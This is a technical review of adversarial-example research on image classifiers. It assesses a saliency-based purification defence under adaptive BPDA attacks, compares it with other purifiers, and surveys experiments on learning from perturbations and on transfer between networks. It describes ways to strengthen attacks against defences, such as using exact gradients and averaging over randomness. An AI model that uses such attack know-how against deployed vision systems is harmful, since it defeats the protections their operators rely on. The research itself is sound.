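Fu and colleagues conclude that the defence "could retain defense capacity on BPDA". This is fair in a limited sense, since an accuracy of 52.98% is much better than an undefended classifier would manage. But accuracy under BPDA is 33 points lower than under PGD on CIFAR-10, and about two-fifths lower on CIFAR-100. The BPDA results are the more meaningful measure of robustness, and Fu and colleagues report them in one sentence and a small table.

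Even these accuracies are upper limits, because a better attack might lower them. On CIFAR-100, black-box AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 21.86%, below the 23.83% under BPDA. An attacker who knows the defence could also run the black-box attack, so this BPDA test did not find the worst case. Fu and colleagues do not state how many steps the BPDA attack used or which parts of the defence it approximated.

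The approximation also discards information that the attacker has, because PSSR's generator is an ordinary neural network with a usable gradient and only the mask needs an approximation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested their own purifier, also an ordinary network, on MNIST with both approximate and real gradients. BPDA with PGD, which uses the approximation, caused errors on 24.70% of images. A targeted PGD attack with the real gradients caused errors on 58.52%, even though targeted attacks are harder because they must produce a particular wrong label. An attack on PSSR that used exact gradients for the generator and an approximation only for the mask might therefore do much better than the one Fu and colleagues ran.

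With BPDA, an attacker can often prevent the defence from recovering the true class, even though the defence still removes the salient pixels. On CIFAR-10, at least 47% of images can be perturbed so that they get a wrong label after removal and restoration. The attack can change both the mask and the remaining pixels, so the trivial part of its δ need not resemble that of an ordinary PGD perturbation. Anything the ordinary perturbations had in common was partly due to the attacks not having to overcome the defence.

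### Other defences that rely on what attacks share

Several groups have built defences on the idea that different attacks leave a common trace. They look for it in different places, but generally not in the perturbation itself.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues train a purifier with an encoder that turns an adversarial image into a set of features and a decoder that reconstructs the clean image from them. A second network is trained to predict from the features which attack produced the image. The encoder is trained to make this network give every attack the same probability, so that the features contain as little information as possible about the type of attack. Another term in the training loss pushes the features for each attack towards the same bell-curve distribution, to help with attacks that differ greatly from those in training.

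This is a more direct way to enforce invariance than a saliency mask, because the training penalises any trace of the attack's identity. When Zhou, Liu and colleagues removed the term that hides the type of attack, the purifier became much less effective against unseen attacks. The purifier's loss does not use the classifier's output, so training does not directly reward perturbations that suit one classifier. After training the purifier on attacks against a ResNet, they placed it in front of two other architectures and attacked those with AutoAttack. Accuracy was 63.06% and 62.41%, compared with 61.06% for the original ResNet.

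The purifier was again weak under an adaptive attack. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 39.25% under 100 steps of PGD and BPDA, though an earlier purifier reached only 10.49% in the same test. The invariant features in this work are properties of the clean image that survive the attack. They support the idea that an adversarial image still shows its true class, but give no reason to think that δ has a robust part.

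Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Adversarial Noise via Information Discard and Robust Representation Restoration*, come closest to the design of PSSR. They use complementary masks to hide different parts of an adversarial image and train a denoising network to restore what is missing. They argue that masking breaks up the spatial structure of the perturbation, while the restored image keeps "the robust features of natural information". So they, too, place the robust content in the clean image. They also warn that a denoiser can fail, and even do harm, when the attacker has full knowledge of the system.

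Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *AMRM-Pure* that adversarial perturbations can disrupt how a network fills in missing image content. They used a masked autoencoder, a network that hides some square patches of an image and reconstructs them from the visible ones. They hid half of each image and perturbed the images with AutoAttack. Even small perturbations sharply changed which visible patches the network relied on, and its reconstructions became worse. In one example, it reconstructed a hole in a roll of tape from distant patches with different colours and shapes instead of from a similar hole nearby.

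After half the perturbation was deleted, the other half therefore still harmed the restoration network. This tests the trivial part only indirectly, because the masked autoencoder hides patches at random and the visible ones include salient pixels. PSSR's generator also has the advantage of training on attacked images. But the result shows why a part of δ that is harmless to the classifier could still cause errors in the generator's output.

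AMRM-Pure uses this sensitivity to defend against attacks. It changes the incoming image in small steps, much as PGD does, but in the direction that lowers the reconstruction error. This assumes that an image whose patches predict each other well is probably close to a clean one. The strongest version uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages, and fine-tunes it with a classification loss. The defence relies on regularities of natural images and does not need the attacks to have anything in common.

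Ma and colleagues look for a common feature in the classifier's output. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how uncertain a set of class probabilities is. A classifier's low-entropy answers are usually right on clean images, but on adversarial images it often gives wrong answers with low entropy, and stronger attacks tend to lower the entropy further. The defence first changes the image to raise the entropy, which moves it away from the confident wrong answer, and then lowers the entropy again in the hope of reaching a confident correct one. In the main tests, the defence is an addition to SOAP, an existing purifier.

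Adversarial images share this low-entropy property mostly because of what common attacks optimize. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, so it ends with a confident error. CW stops closer to the boundary between classes, and Ma and colleagues found its images harder to tell from clean ones. They also found that adversarial patches, which cover part of an image with a visible pattern, do not show the property at all. When patches covered half of the image, the network's accuracy was 16.20% with their defence and 17.60% without it.

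The table compares four of these defences on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Classifier | Clean images | AutoAttack | Strongest reported attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | ResNet18 | 81.56% | 82.48% | 52.98% (BPDA) |
| Zhou, Liu and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 91.79% | 61.06% | 39.25% (BPDA with PGD) |
| Ma and colleagues | ResNet18 | 78.82% | 70.48% | 18.70% (BPDA) |
| Dou and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 93.11% | 75.83% | 62.13% (PGD with EOT) |

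The figures in the last column are not comparable across defences because the attacks differ in strength. Ma and colleagues attacked their defence with 1,000 steps and averaged the gradients from several stages of the purification. The defence still did better than SOAP alone, which kept 3.60%, but on a WideResNet it kept 20.50%, only 3.3 points more than the same network with no defence. No attack of this kind on PSSR has been reported, so its 52.98% does not show that it is more robust than Ma and colleagues' defence.

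Every defence in the table scores at least 13 points lower under the strongest attack than under AutoAttack. AMRM-Pure shows this gap even though Dou and colleagues gave AutoAttack the purifier's full gradients. They write that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based defences because of gradient obfuscation. Their stronger test used 200 steps of PGD and averaged 20 gradients at each step.

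Dou and colleagues list three adversarially trained networks for comparison, all WideResNet-28-10s from papers published between 2021 and 2023. These networks were trained with a million additional images and kept between 60.73% and 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack. They have no purifier to obscure the gradient, so AutoAttack is a more reliable test for them. Dou and colleagues compare these results with AMRM-Pure's 75.83% and conclude that AMRM-Pure is clearly better. Under the stronger attack, however, AMRM-Pure keeps 62.13%, which is about level with the best of the three. Dou and colleagues tested on samples of 512 images, so a difference of one or two points is within the sampling error. PSSR's 52.98% under BPDA is about 8 to 10 points below the three networks, although its classifier is smaller and it did not use the extra images.

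## Testing whether a model can learn from perturbations alone

When a defence succeeds, the right answer may come from the clean content of the image. Ilyas and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training a new network on perturbed images with the target labels. In this experiment, called perturbation learning, δ is the only reliable predictor of those labels that also works on clean images. Perturbation learning has produced the best evidence that perturbations contain something that generalizes.

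### The procedure

The experiment has six steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image x with true label y, choose a target class t.
3. Search within the size limit for the δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, t) as small as possible, so that the classifier labels x + δ as t.
4. Store x + δ with the label t and discard y.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pairs alone, in the ordinary way.
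6. Test the new network on clean test images with their correct labels.

A photograph of a frog might enter the new training set with the label "horse". It still looks like a frog, so to a person the whole set seems mislabelled. In the test, the network has to recognise ordinary photographs of horses, which it can do only if the perturbation added to the frog resembles something in those photographs.

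Training a new network on attacked images and testing it on clean ones is a stricter test than fooling a classifier or meeting the formal definition of a non-robust feature. Suppose a classifier adds the output of a reliable ear detector to its response to a meaningless pattern. The sum is useful on clean images because of the ears, and an attacker can reverse it by drawing the pattern, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature. But a new network trained on the attacked images would learn only the pattern, which doesn't help classify clean images. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions allow such combinations and argue that the training results rule them out as the full explanation.

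### Random and shifted target labels

They chose the target class t in two ways. With random labels, t is equally likely to be any class, whatever the image shows. A tenth of the frogs in CIFAR-10 keep the label "frog" by chance, and just as many get each of the other labels, so the visible frog gives no information about t.

With shifted labels, t is always the next class in the list, and the last class wraps around to the first. Every frog image is labeled "horse" and every horse image is labeled "ship". The visible content therefore predicts the training label perfectly. A network that relied on it would fit the training set without error, but it would classify frogs as horses at test time and score 0% on the clean test images.

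Shifted labels are therefore harder. The network has to learn the signal in δ even though an easier cue is sufficient during training, and at test time that signal has to outweigh the misleading cue. With random labels, a network that had learned nothing would score 10%. The same score with shifted labels can reflect some learning from perturbations, because a network that had learned only the visible content would score below 10%.

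The table gives the original results and a replication by Crawford and colleagues. Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
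| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

The result for random labels on CIFAR-10 replicated almost exactly after seven years. The result for shifted labels fell by 10 points to 33.4%, which is still far above the 10% expected by chance and the 0% expected if the model relied only on the visible content. Shifted labels probably make the result more sensitive to training details, because two strong cues compete and a small change in their balance can alter many predictions.

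The effect also appears in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with random targets on five datasets, including X-rays, CT scans and tissue samples. They limited the perturbations to 4/255, half of what Fu and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the new network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) of 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% for a network trained on the original images.

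On PneumoniaMNIST, which has only two classes, the new network reached 81.62%. This result is hard to judge because Mouton and colleagues do not say whether the random target could be the true class. If it could, about half of the images kept their correct labels. Otherwise, every label was reversed, which makes the experiment a shifted-label test.

A model cannot always learn from perturbations alone. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing that generalizes.

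*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) used an attack that pushed the images in each CIFAR-10 class towards a fixed target class, such as cats towards "frog" and frogs towards "truck", and labelled the images with their targets. The experimenters then removed every image of a cat and trained a network on the rest. The network still recognised clean cats at test time, so it must have learned what cats are like from the perturbations on images of another class that the attack had pushed towards "cat".

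The same network failed on clean frogs and tended to call them trucks. Only the cat images had carried perturbations towards "frog", and those perturbations were gone. The network had learned about frogs only from their visible appearance, which was always labelled "truck". So the network learned from both the visible content and the perturbations, and the visible content determined the answer when no perturbation signal opposed it.

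### Leakage

A network might succeed at this test without using the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The source image may, for instance, already contain something from the target class. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) gives the example of a frog photograph labeled "horse" that has horses in the background.

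With truly random targets, this should not matter much. Horses in the background would be as common under the label "ship" as under the label "horse", so they would not help the network on average. But if the experimenters kept only the images on which the attack succeeded, frogs with a horse in the background might be over-represented among the images labeled "horse", because it is easier to get them classified as horses.

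The attack might also add faint traces of robust features of the target class, such as a hint of a horse's outline. Each trace may be too weak for a person to notice, but a network can detect the pattern by averaging over tens of thousands of images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy obtained with random labels.

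This kind of leakage matters for the claim by Fu and colleagues because a faint robust cue inside δ would be a robust component of the perturbation in a fairly literal sense, and it would generalize to clean images. Of the findings from perturbation learning, this is probably the closest to their claim. But the cue is evidence for the attacker's class, and Goh's estimate is for whole perturbations, so the estimate does not show whether the cue lies on the trivial pixels.

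Shifted labels partly guard against both kinds of leakage. Each image's robust features clearly indicate y, so a model that learns to associate those features with the shifted labels will tend to predict the wrong class at test time. A faint trace of t would have to outweigh this effect, so it is unlikely to explain an accuracy of 33% or 44%.

Kumano and colleagues removed the source image by adding perturbations to pure noise. They drew every pixel at random, chose a random target class and ran the attack. They then trained a new network on the perturbed noise, so it saw no natural images before the test. They compared this with perturbations on natural images, using three kinds of limit on perturbation size and three datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes.

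| Dataset | Limit on the perturbation | Natural images, random labels | Natural images, shifted labels | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 pixels | 28.4% | 0.71% | 33.2% |
| MNIST | L2 size 2.0 | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| MNIST | L-infinity size 0.3 | 89.1% | 10.3% | 31.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 35 pixels | 10.5% | 1.31% | 26.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | L2 size 2.0 | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | L-infinity size 0.3 | 61.4% | 22.9% | 26.2% |
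| CIFAR-10 | 150 pixels | 54.9% | 16.8% | 9.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 size 0.5 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity size 0.1 | 77.2% | 51.5% | 9.74% |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the networks trained on perturbed noise scored between 26% and 33%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. The noise contained no source image that could leak information, so the signal must have come from δ. On CIFAR-10, the networks scored no better than chance. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too different from photographs for a network to learn features that transfer. δ may still contain the signal on CIFAR-10, since networks trained on natural images perturbed within the same limits scored 55% to 77%, but the noise experiment, which is the cleanest control, does not confirm this.

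Noise also doesn't reduce the leakage Goh describes, because the attack itself creates it. At an L-infinity limit of 0.3 on MNIST, a perturbation may well include strokes a person could see.

In the shifted-label test with sparse perturbations, the visible content outweighed the perturbations. On MNIST with 10 altered pixels, accuracy was 0.71%, far below chance, evidently because the network had learned to recognize the digit and output the next one. Accuracy for the L-infinity limit on MNIST was 10.3%, and although this is close to chance, it probably means that what the network learned from the perturbations sometimes outweighed what it learned from the digits.

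Some of these perturbations are large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is about three times the 8/255 limit used in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Kumano and colleagues also drew random targets only from the nine wrong classes, so a visible frog was slight evidence against the label "frog". If anything, this should have lowered their scores a little.

### A perturbation as a sum of training images

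Kumano and colleagues also explain mathematically why δ should contain class information. They consider two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network with one hidden layer and a leaky ReLU activation, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant γ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the hidden layer, in infinitely small steps and for an unlimited time.

Their starting point is an earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues. If the N training images x₁, …, x_N are nearly orthogonal to each other as lists of numbers, the trained network classifies any image z by the sign of a linear score:

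s(z) = Σ λₖ yₖ (xₖ · z)

The sum runs over all training images, yₖ is the label of xₖ, and every weight λₖ is positive. The network in effect adds up the training labels, weighting each by λₖ and by the inner product of xₖ with z. If we define the vector q = Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ, then s(z) = q · z.

The gradient of s(z) with respect to z is q, whatever z is. An attacker with an L2 limit of ε who wants to push image xₙ towards the class tₙ therefore uses

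δₙ = ε tₙ q / ‖q‖

Since q is a weighted sum of training images, the perturbation is too. It looks like noise because it adds up thousands of images, half of them with a minus sign. But near-orthogonal images cannot cancel each other out, so the sum retains information about all of them.

Now a second network trains on the images xₙ + δₙ with the labels tₙ. If these images are also nearly orthogonal, the same theorem applies with new positive weights μₙ, and the second network's score is

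Σ μₙ tₙ (xₙ + δₙ) · z = Σ μₙ tₙ (xₙ · z) + Σ μₙ tₙ² ε (q · z) / ‖q‖

The labels tₙ are +1 or −1, so tₙ² is always 1. This is the central step. When the target flips, the perturbation and the label both change sign, and their product stays the same. Every image therefore teaches the second network the same lesson about δ, however the attacker chose the targets. Dividing by the sum of the weights, which doesn't affect the sign, gives

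[Σ μₙ tₙ (xₙ · z) / Σ μₙ] + ε s(z) / ‖q‖

The part in brackets is the mislabelling term, the effect of natural images with the wrong labels. The rest is the perturbation term, a positive multiple of the first network's score. When the perturbation term is larger in absolute value, the second network classifies z as the first one does, although it was never trained on a correctly labelled set.

### When the perturbation term wins

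The perturbation term grows in proportion to ε. With random labels, it also grows relative to the mislabelling term as the number of images increases, because the images' contributions to the mislabelling term largely cancel while their contributions to the perturbation term all add up.

The simplest case shows the sizes involved. Suppose there are 10,000 exactly orthogonal training images with equal length R and equal weights, and ε is 0.001R. Suppose also that a clean test image z has a small positive inner product c with every training image of its own class, and −c with every training image of the other class.

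| Target labels | Mislabelling term | Perturbation term | Prediction for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 0.01c, with either sign | 0.1c | Correct |
| Always the wrong class | −c | 0.1c | Wrong |

With random labels, the mislabelling term averages 10,000 random signs, which mostly cancel and reduce it to about c/√10,000, or 0.01c. The perturbation term is ten times as large, about 0.1c. If every label is wrong, the signs don't cancel, so the mislabelling term is ten times as large as the perturbation term and points in the wrong direction.

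This matches the experimental finding that shifted labels are harder, but it overstates the difficulty. A shift turns every label into its opposite when there are two classes, whereas among ten classes a frog labelled "horse" is a misleading example for only one of the nine others. The theorem also limits ε so tightly that in this simple case the perturbation term can never dominate when all labels are wrong. To explain why networks still learn from such labels, Kumano and colleagues have to assume further that ordinary classifiers rely only on non-robust features.

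Even with random labels, the theorem does not cover test images that strongly resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest. If z is an exact copy of a training image in the example above, the mislabelling term is ten times the perturbation term, and the second network predicts that image's random label. This rarely matters in practice, because test sets seldom include near-copies of training images.

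The exception disappears when the perturbations are added to noise. The two networks agree on any given input with a probability of at least 99.99%, given enough pixels and noise images. Kumano and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 10,000 pixel values per image. A network trained on 10,000 noise images with L2 perturbations correctly labeled 99% of the first network's training images, compared with 50% for a network trained on noise without perturbations.

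The theory also covers perturbations of a few pixels. If the attacker changes only the pixels where q has its largest entries, the perturbation is still a weighted sum of training images, with all other pixels set to zero. The perturbation term grows with the square root of the number of altered pixels. In the artificial data, altering 500 of the 10,000 values gave 93% accuracy, altering 10 gave 64%, and altering one gave 51%, which is no better than guessing.

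These artificial experiments use the term "class features" unusually, because the first network's training images were random noise with randomly assigned labels, so no pattern could distinguish the classes in new data. The second network recovered labels that the first had memorised. The theory therefore shows that perturbations carry what the first network learned, which may be a real feature of the classes or an accident of its training set. Only experiments with natural test images, such as those of Ilyas and colleagues, can show that perturbations carry real features.

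The assumptions are also far from practice. For images of equal length, "nearly orthogonal" means that the cosine of the angle between any two must be less than 1/(3N), which is 1/150,000 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. These images have 3,072 dimensions, so at most 3,072 of them could be exactly orthogonal, and photographs have shared features, such as general brightness, that keep their cosines far from zero. The theorem also requires the perturbation limit ε to shrink as the number of images grows, whereas real attacks use the same limit regardless of dataset size.

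### Wide networks and any data

A later paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), drops most of these assumptions. The images can follow any distribution, ε can have any size and training can stop at any time. The attack is an ordinary single gradient step against the network itself. The activation function can be a standard ReLU, and many loss functions are allowed. There are still only two classes and one hidden layer, which now has to be very wide.

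Width helps because of an effect called lazy training. In a very wide network, each hidden unit's weights barely move during training, so for a given image nearly all units that were active at the start remain active. The network then behaves almost like a linear model, which makes its gradient easy to calculate. With the simplest loss function, the perturbation for image xₙ is parallel to

(T/N) Σ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + ξₙ

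where T is the first network's training time. The factor Φ is positive and is larger for pairs of images that are more alike. The perturbation is thus still a weighted sum of training images, but each image now has its own sum, in which similar images count for more. The remainder ξₙ comes from the network's random starting weights. It matters less as the training time and the number of pixels increase.

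This remainder is the part of δ that would differ between two copies of a network trained on the same images, so the theory can accommodate something like the quirks of individual networks that He and colleagues measured.

The second network can now train on the perturbations by themselves, with no image underneath, which is an even stricter version of the noise experiment. The theorem guarantees that it gives z the same label as the first network, with high probability, if z meets three conditions. They involve simplified versions of the two networks' scores:

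f̂(z) = (1/N) Σₙ yₙ Φ(xₙ, z) (xₙ · z)

ĝ(z) = (1/N²) Σₙ Φ(δₙ, z) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) (xₖ · z)

- The size of f̂(z) must exceed a threshold, which means that z is not too close to the first network's decision boundary.
- The size of ĝ(z) must exceed another threshold, which falls as ε, the number of images and the training times increase.
- f̂(z) and ĝ(z) must have the same sign.

More pixels always make the two thresholds easier to meet, provided that ε grows in step with the length of the images. More training images or more training time help only up to a point. The signs always agree if z consistently resembles the images of one class more than those of the other, but they may differ if z resembles half of the training images in each class and is unlike the other half.

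For perturbations on natural images, the threshold for ĝ(z) has an additional term from the images themselves, which takes more training examples to overcome. This is another form of the mislabelling term, and it fits the idea that the source image distracts from the signal in δ.

The theory requires a very wide network, in which the number of hidden units exceeds roughly the square of the number of pixel values multiplied by the square of the total training time. For CIFAR-10, the first factor alone is about 9.4 million. In experiments on artificial data with up to 100 dimensions, however, about 100 units were enough. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation: such a shallow network works with raw pixels, so the theory describes perturbations as mixtures of whole images. Deep networks detect parts and textures, and attacks on them probably manipulate those features.

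Both theorems are about agreement between two networks, so if the first network is wrong about z, the second will be too. Kumano and colleagues also state in the earlier paper that they do not consider whether the features in a perturbation are robust.

### What the theory implies for the trivial part

Neither paper analyses the trivial part of δ. The sparse perturbations in the earlier paper keep the pixels with the largest gradients, which correspond to Fu and colleagues' salient part. But the formula extends easily to the remaining pixels. The following is an inference from Kumano and colleagues' theory, not one of their results.

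Let the trivial mask M_t be the same for every image. In the near-orthogonal model, this is also what a saliency map would give, because the gradient of the score is q everywhere. Add only the trivial part of each perturbation to its clean image, label the result tₙ and train a second network. Provided that the new images are still nearly orthogonal, its score is

[Σ μₙ tₙ (xₙ · z) / Σ μₙ] + ε s(M_t·z) / ‖q‖

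The mislabelling term has the same form as before because the source images are complete. In the perturbation term, the first network's score for z is replaced by its score for z with the salient pixels set to zero. The second network therefore learns to classify an image as the first would if given only the trivial pixels.

This is a copy of the original signal, weakened by an amount that depends on the test image, the classifier and the attack. For a test image that lies exactly along q, the fraction of the signal that the trivial part keeps equals its share of the attack's effect. In the bell-curve classifier, that is about 30% for an L2 attack and 51% for FGSM. In the eight-pixel classifier, where two pixels dominate, it is 6% for L2 and 30% for FGSM. In the example with 10,000 images and random labels, a 30% share would reduce the perturbation term from ten times the mislabelling term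 to three times, which is still enough to give the right answer.

A network that had learned only from the trivial part would have no basis for classifying some images. One is the clean image B in the eight-pixel example, which got its whole score from the two salient pixels.

In a deep network, the saliency mask changes from image to image. If we keep the linear score but allow a different mask for each image, the signal at each pixel is multiplied by the weighted share of images in which that pixel is trivial. A pixel that is salient in half of the images would still contribute half of its signal. Varying masks would therefore spread the signal over more pixels without destroying it.

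However, the shape of a mask computed from the adversarial image could reveal the target label t. Adding the trivial part to a complete clean image leaves no holes, and computing the mask from the clean image before choosing t at random prevents the outline of the altered area from revealing t.

If the inference is right, a model can learn from the trivial part of the perturbations even when it is too weak to change the label of a single image, because it can still be consistent across thousands of images.

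In the linear model, the trivial part of δₙ changes the first network's score for an image by a positive multiple of tₙ, so it always pushes the score towards the attacker's class. If the image shows a frog and the target is "horse", all the signal in the trivial part is evidence for "horse". A defence that used this signal as evidence of the image's true class would do worse. To benefit from the signal, the defence would have to treat it as a sign of the attacker's target and discount it, which Fu and colleagues do not propose.

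The theory suggests that perturbations from different attacks on the same network with the same target would share some of the same weighted sum of training images, on both the trivial and the salient pixels. But this shared component would push the network towards the wrong label rather than preserve the true class.

No published experiment appears to have trained a network on the trivial part alone. The closest experiment, by Kumano and colleagues, used sparse perturbations, which test the salient part instead. At each step, their attack let the pixel with the largest gradient change and left the rest of the image untouched. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, networks trained on perturbations of 150 such pixels reached 54.9% accuracy, compared with about 77% for perturbations that could cover the whole image. The attack could change each chosen pixel by any amount, so these changes were stronger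 than the salient part of an ordinary PGD perturbation. Still, the results show that a network can learn a good deal about the target class from the kind of pixels that Fu and colleagues' defence removes.

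## Testing whether the signal transfers between models

Perturbations most likely transfer between networks because both networks learned from similar data, so transfer suggests that δ contains a pattern from the data and not just a quirk of one set of weights. Testing transfer also takes less compute than testing whether a network can learn from the perturbations, because the experimenter doesn't have to train a network on perturbed images.

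Ilyas and colleagues connected the two tests. They trained five architectures on images they had perturbed against a ResNet-50 and given shifted labels. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images. Five architectures is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if the same features explain both results.

Fu and colleagues claim that the trivial part generalizes across attacks on one network. That would not show that it generalizes across networks, because FGSM and PGD both follow that network's gradient and could exploit a weakness that no other network has.

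In their black-box test, Fu and colleagues trained a substitute network, attacked it and gave the resulting images to the original classifier. On CIFAR-10, the whole perturbations from PGD against the substitute lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy to 1.52%, almost as far as a direct attack did. They do not report adding only the trivial part of these perturbations to the clean images, which would have shown whether that part transfers too.

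### Other reasons for transfer

Transfer can occur simply because two networks compute similar functions. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two networks that give the same output for every image but represent images differently. The first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of image x and w is its output weights. The second has representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, so the matrix Q cancels out. Any change to the pixels therefore affects both outputs equally.

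By contrast, a change r to the internal representation alters the first network's output by w · r and the second's by w · (Qr). If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the strongest attack on the first network is as likely to help the second as to harm it. The average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times the size of its effect on the first, or 3.5% for 512 dimensions.

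Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and found the same contrast. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the attack, while perturbations of internal layers mostly failed on them. A robust part found in one network's activations may therefore have no counterpart in another. The salient and trivial parts of δ are pixel changes, so they can at least be tested on any network.

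Accurate networks can have different weaknesses. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes two models with over 98% accuracy whose adversarial examples transferred more than 60% of the time. On specially altered data, both models were still vulnerable to small perturbations, but to different ones, so an attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trace transfer to the way networks compress information. If a layer has to represent more classes than it has dimensions, the directions for different classes cannot all be at right angles. Evidence for one class then also counts slightly for or against others. In a linear network, the best attack from class j to class k changes the inputs for any class i in proportion to

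wᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where wᵢ is the direction for class i. The attack therefore changes inputs that have nothing to do with either class.

One experiment tested transfer on an artificial task in which the correct class is the one with the largest total input, which made it possible to check that a perturbation had not changed the right answer. When the inputs for different classes were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their class directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%, and correlating them across all classes raised it to 98%. In networks with enough dimensions for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

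A perturbation that transfers may therefore partly reflect how networks compress their classes rather than what the target class looks like. The data still matter in this account. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, the patterns of angles between class directions correlated at 0.80 to 0.99. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to the visual features that classes share.

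### Adversarial examples designed not to transfer

Nakkiran showed that an attack can succeed without a shared signal. The experiment used a ResNet18 as the network under attack, f, and ten more ResNet18s, f₁ to f₁₀, trained from different random starting weights. Nakkiran added a second term to the loss that ordinary targeted PGD lowers:

L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

The second term keeps the ten copies predicting the true class y. While the copies are confident in y, this term's gradient is close to zero and the attack works like PGD. If a step starts to mislead the copies too, the second term opposes it, which limits the attack to changes that affect f but not the copies.

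Nakkiran then tested the examples on a ResNet18 that was not among the ten, and counted a transfer as successful only if that network predicted the chosen target class.

| Limit on δ | Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2, 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
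| L2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Nakkiran's examples are adversarial bugs, and they also fail as training data. With shifted labels and the L-infinity limit, a network trained on PGD examples classified 23.7% of clean test images correctly, compared with 2.5% for a network trained on Nakkiran's examples. The latter network gave the next class in the list for 75.9% of the images, as we would expect if it had learned only from the visible content.

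This result might miss a remaining signal for the target class, because the second term of the loss may add features of the true class to the image, and with shifted labels these would teach the network the wrong answer. Random labels avoid this problem. Crawford and colleagues ran both versions, and networks trained on non-transferring examples scored 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones, far below the results for ordinary perturbations. Since guessing gives 10%, the non-transferring perturbations contain almost nothing from which a network can learn the target class.

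If Nakkiran's perturbations strengthen the true class for other networks, they have something like a protective component. But that component would come from a term in the loss function that rewards it, and FGSM and PGD have no such term.

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which bugs arise without any brittle features in the data. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Black is −1 and white is +1, so a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But a ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels changed its prediction on almost any test image when pixels were altered by 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the data and became vulnerable by memorising the wrong labels.

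In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They added Nakkiran's examples to their comparison of transfer and learning across architectures, and the new point fell on the existing trend line. A new network learned nothing from the examples that did not transfer, which strengthens the case for using transfer as evidence of a learnable signal.

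### Measuring how retrained copies react

Nakkiran's experiment does not show how common bugs are among ordinary perturbations. Crawford and colleagues devised a metric to estimate this:

1. Train the network to be attacked, and four copies with the same architecture and training procedure but different random starting weights.
2. Attack the first network and keep the adversarial images that change its label.
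3. Average the four copies' class probabilities for the clean image, and do the same for the adversarial image.
4. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages.
5. Divide it by the average distance between clean images of the two classes involved, which are the true class and the class of the adversarial label.

The Jensen–Shannon distance compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2. Its usual definition is

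JS(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m))

where KL(p‖m) = Σ p log(p/m) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distance is zero when p and q are equal. Step 5 is necessary because distances between classes are larger in a confident ensemble than in a hesitant one. After this step, a score of 1 means that the copies' output changes as much as if the attacker had replaced the image with a real one from the other class. A score near 0 indicates a bug.

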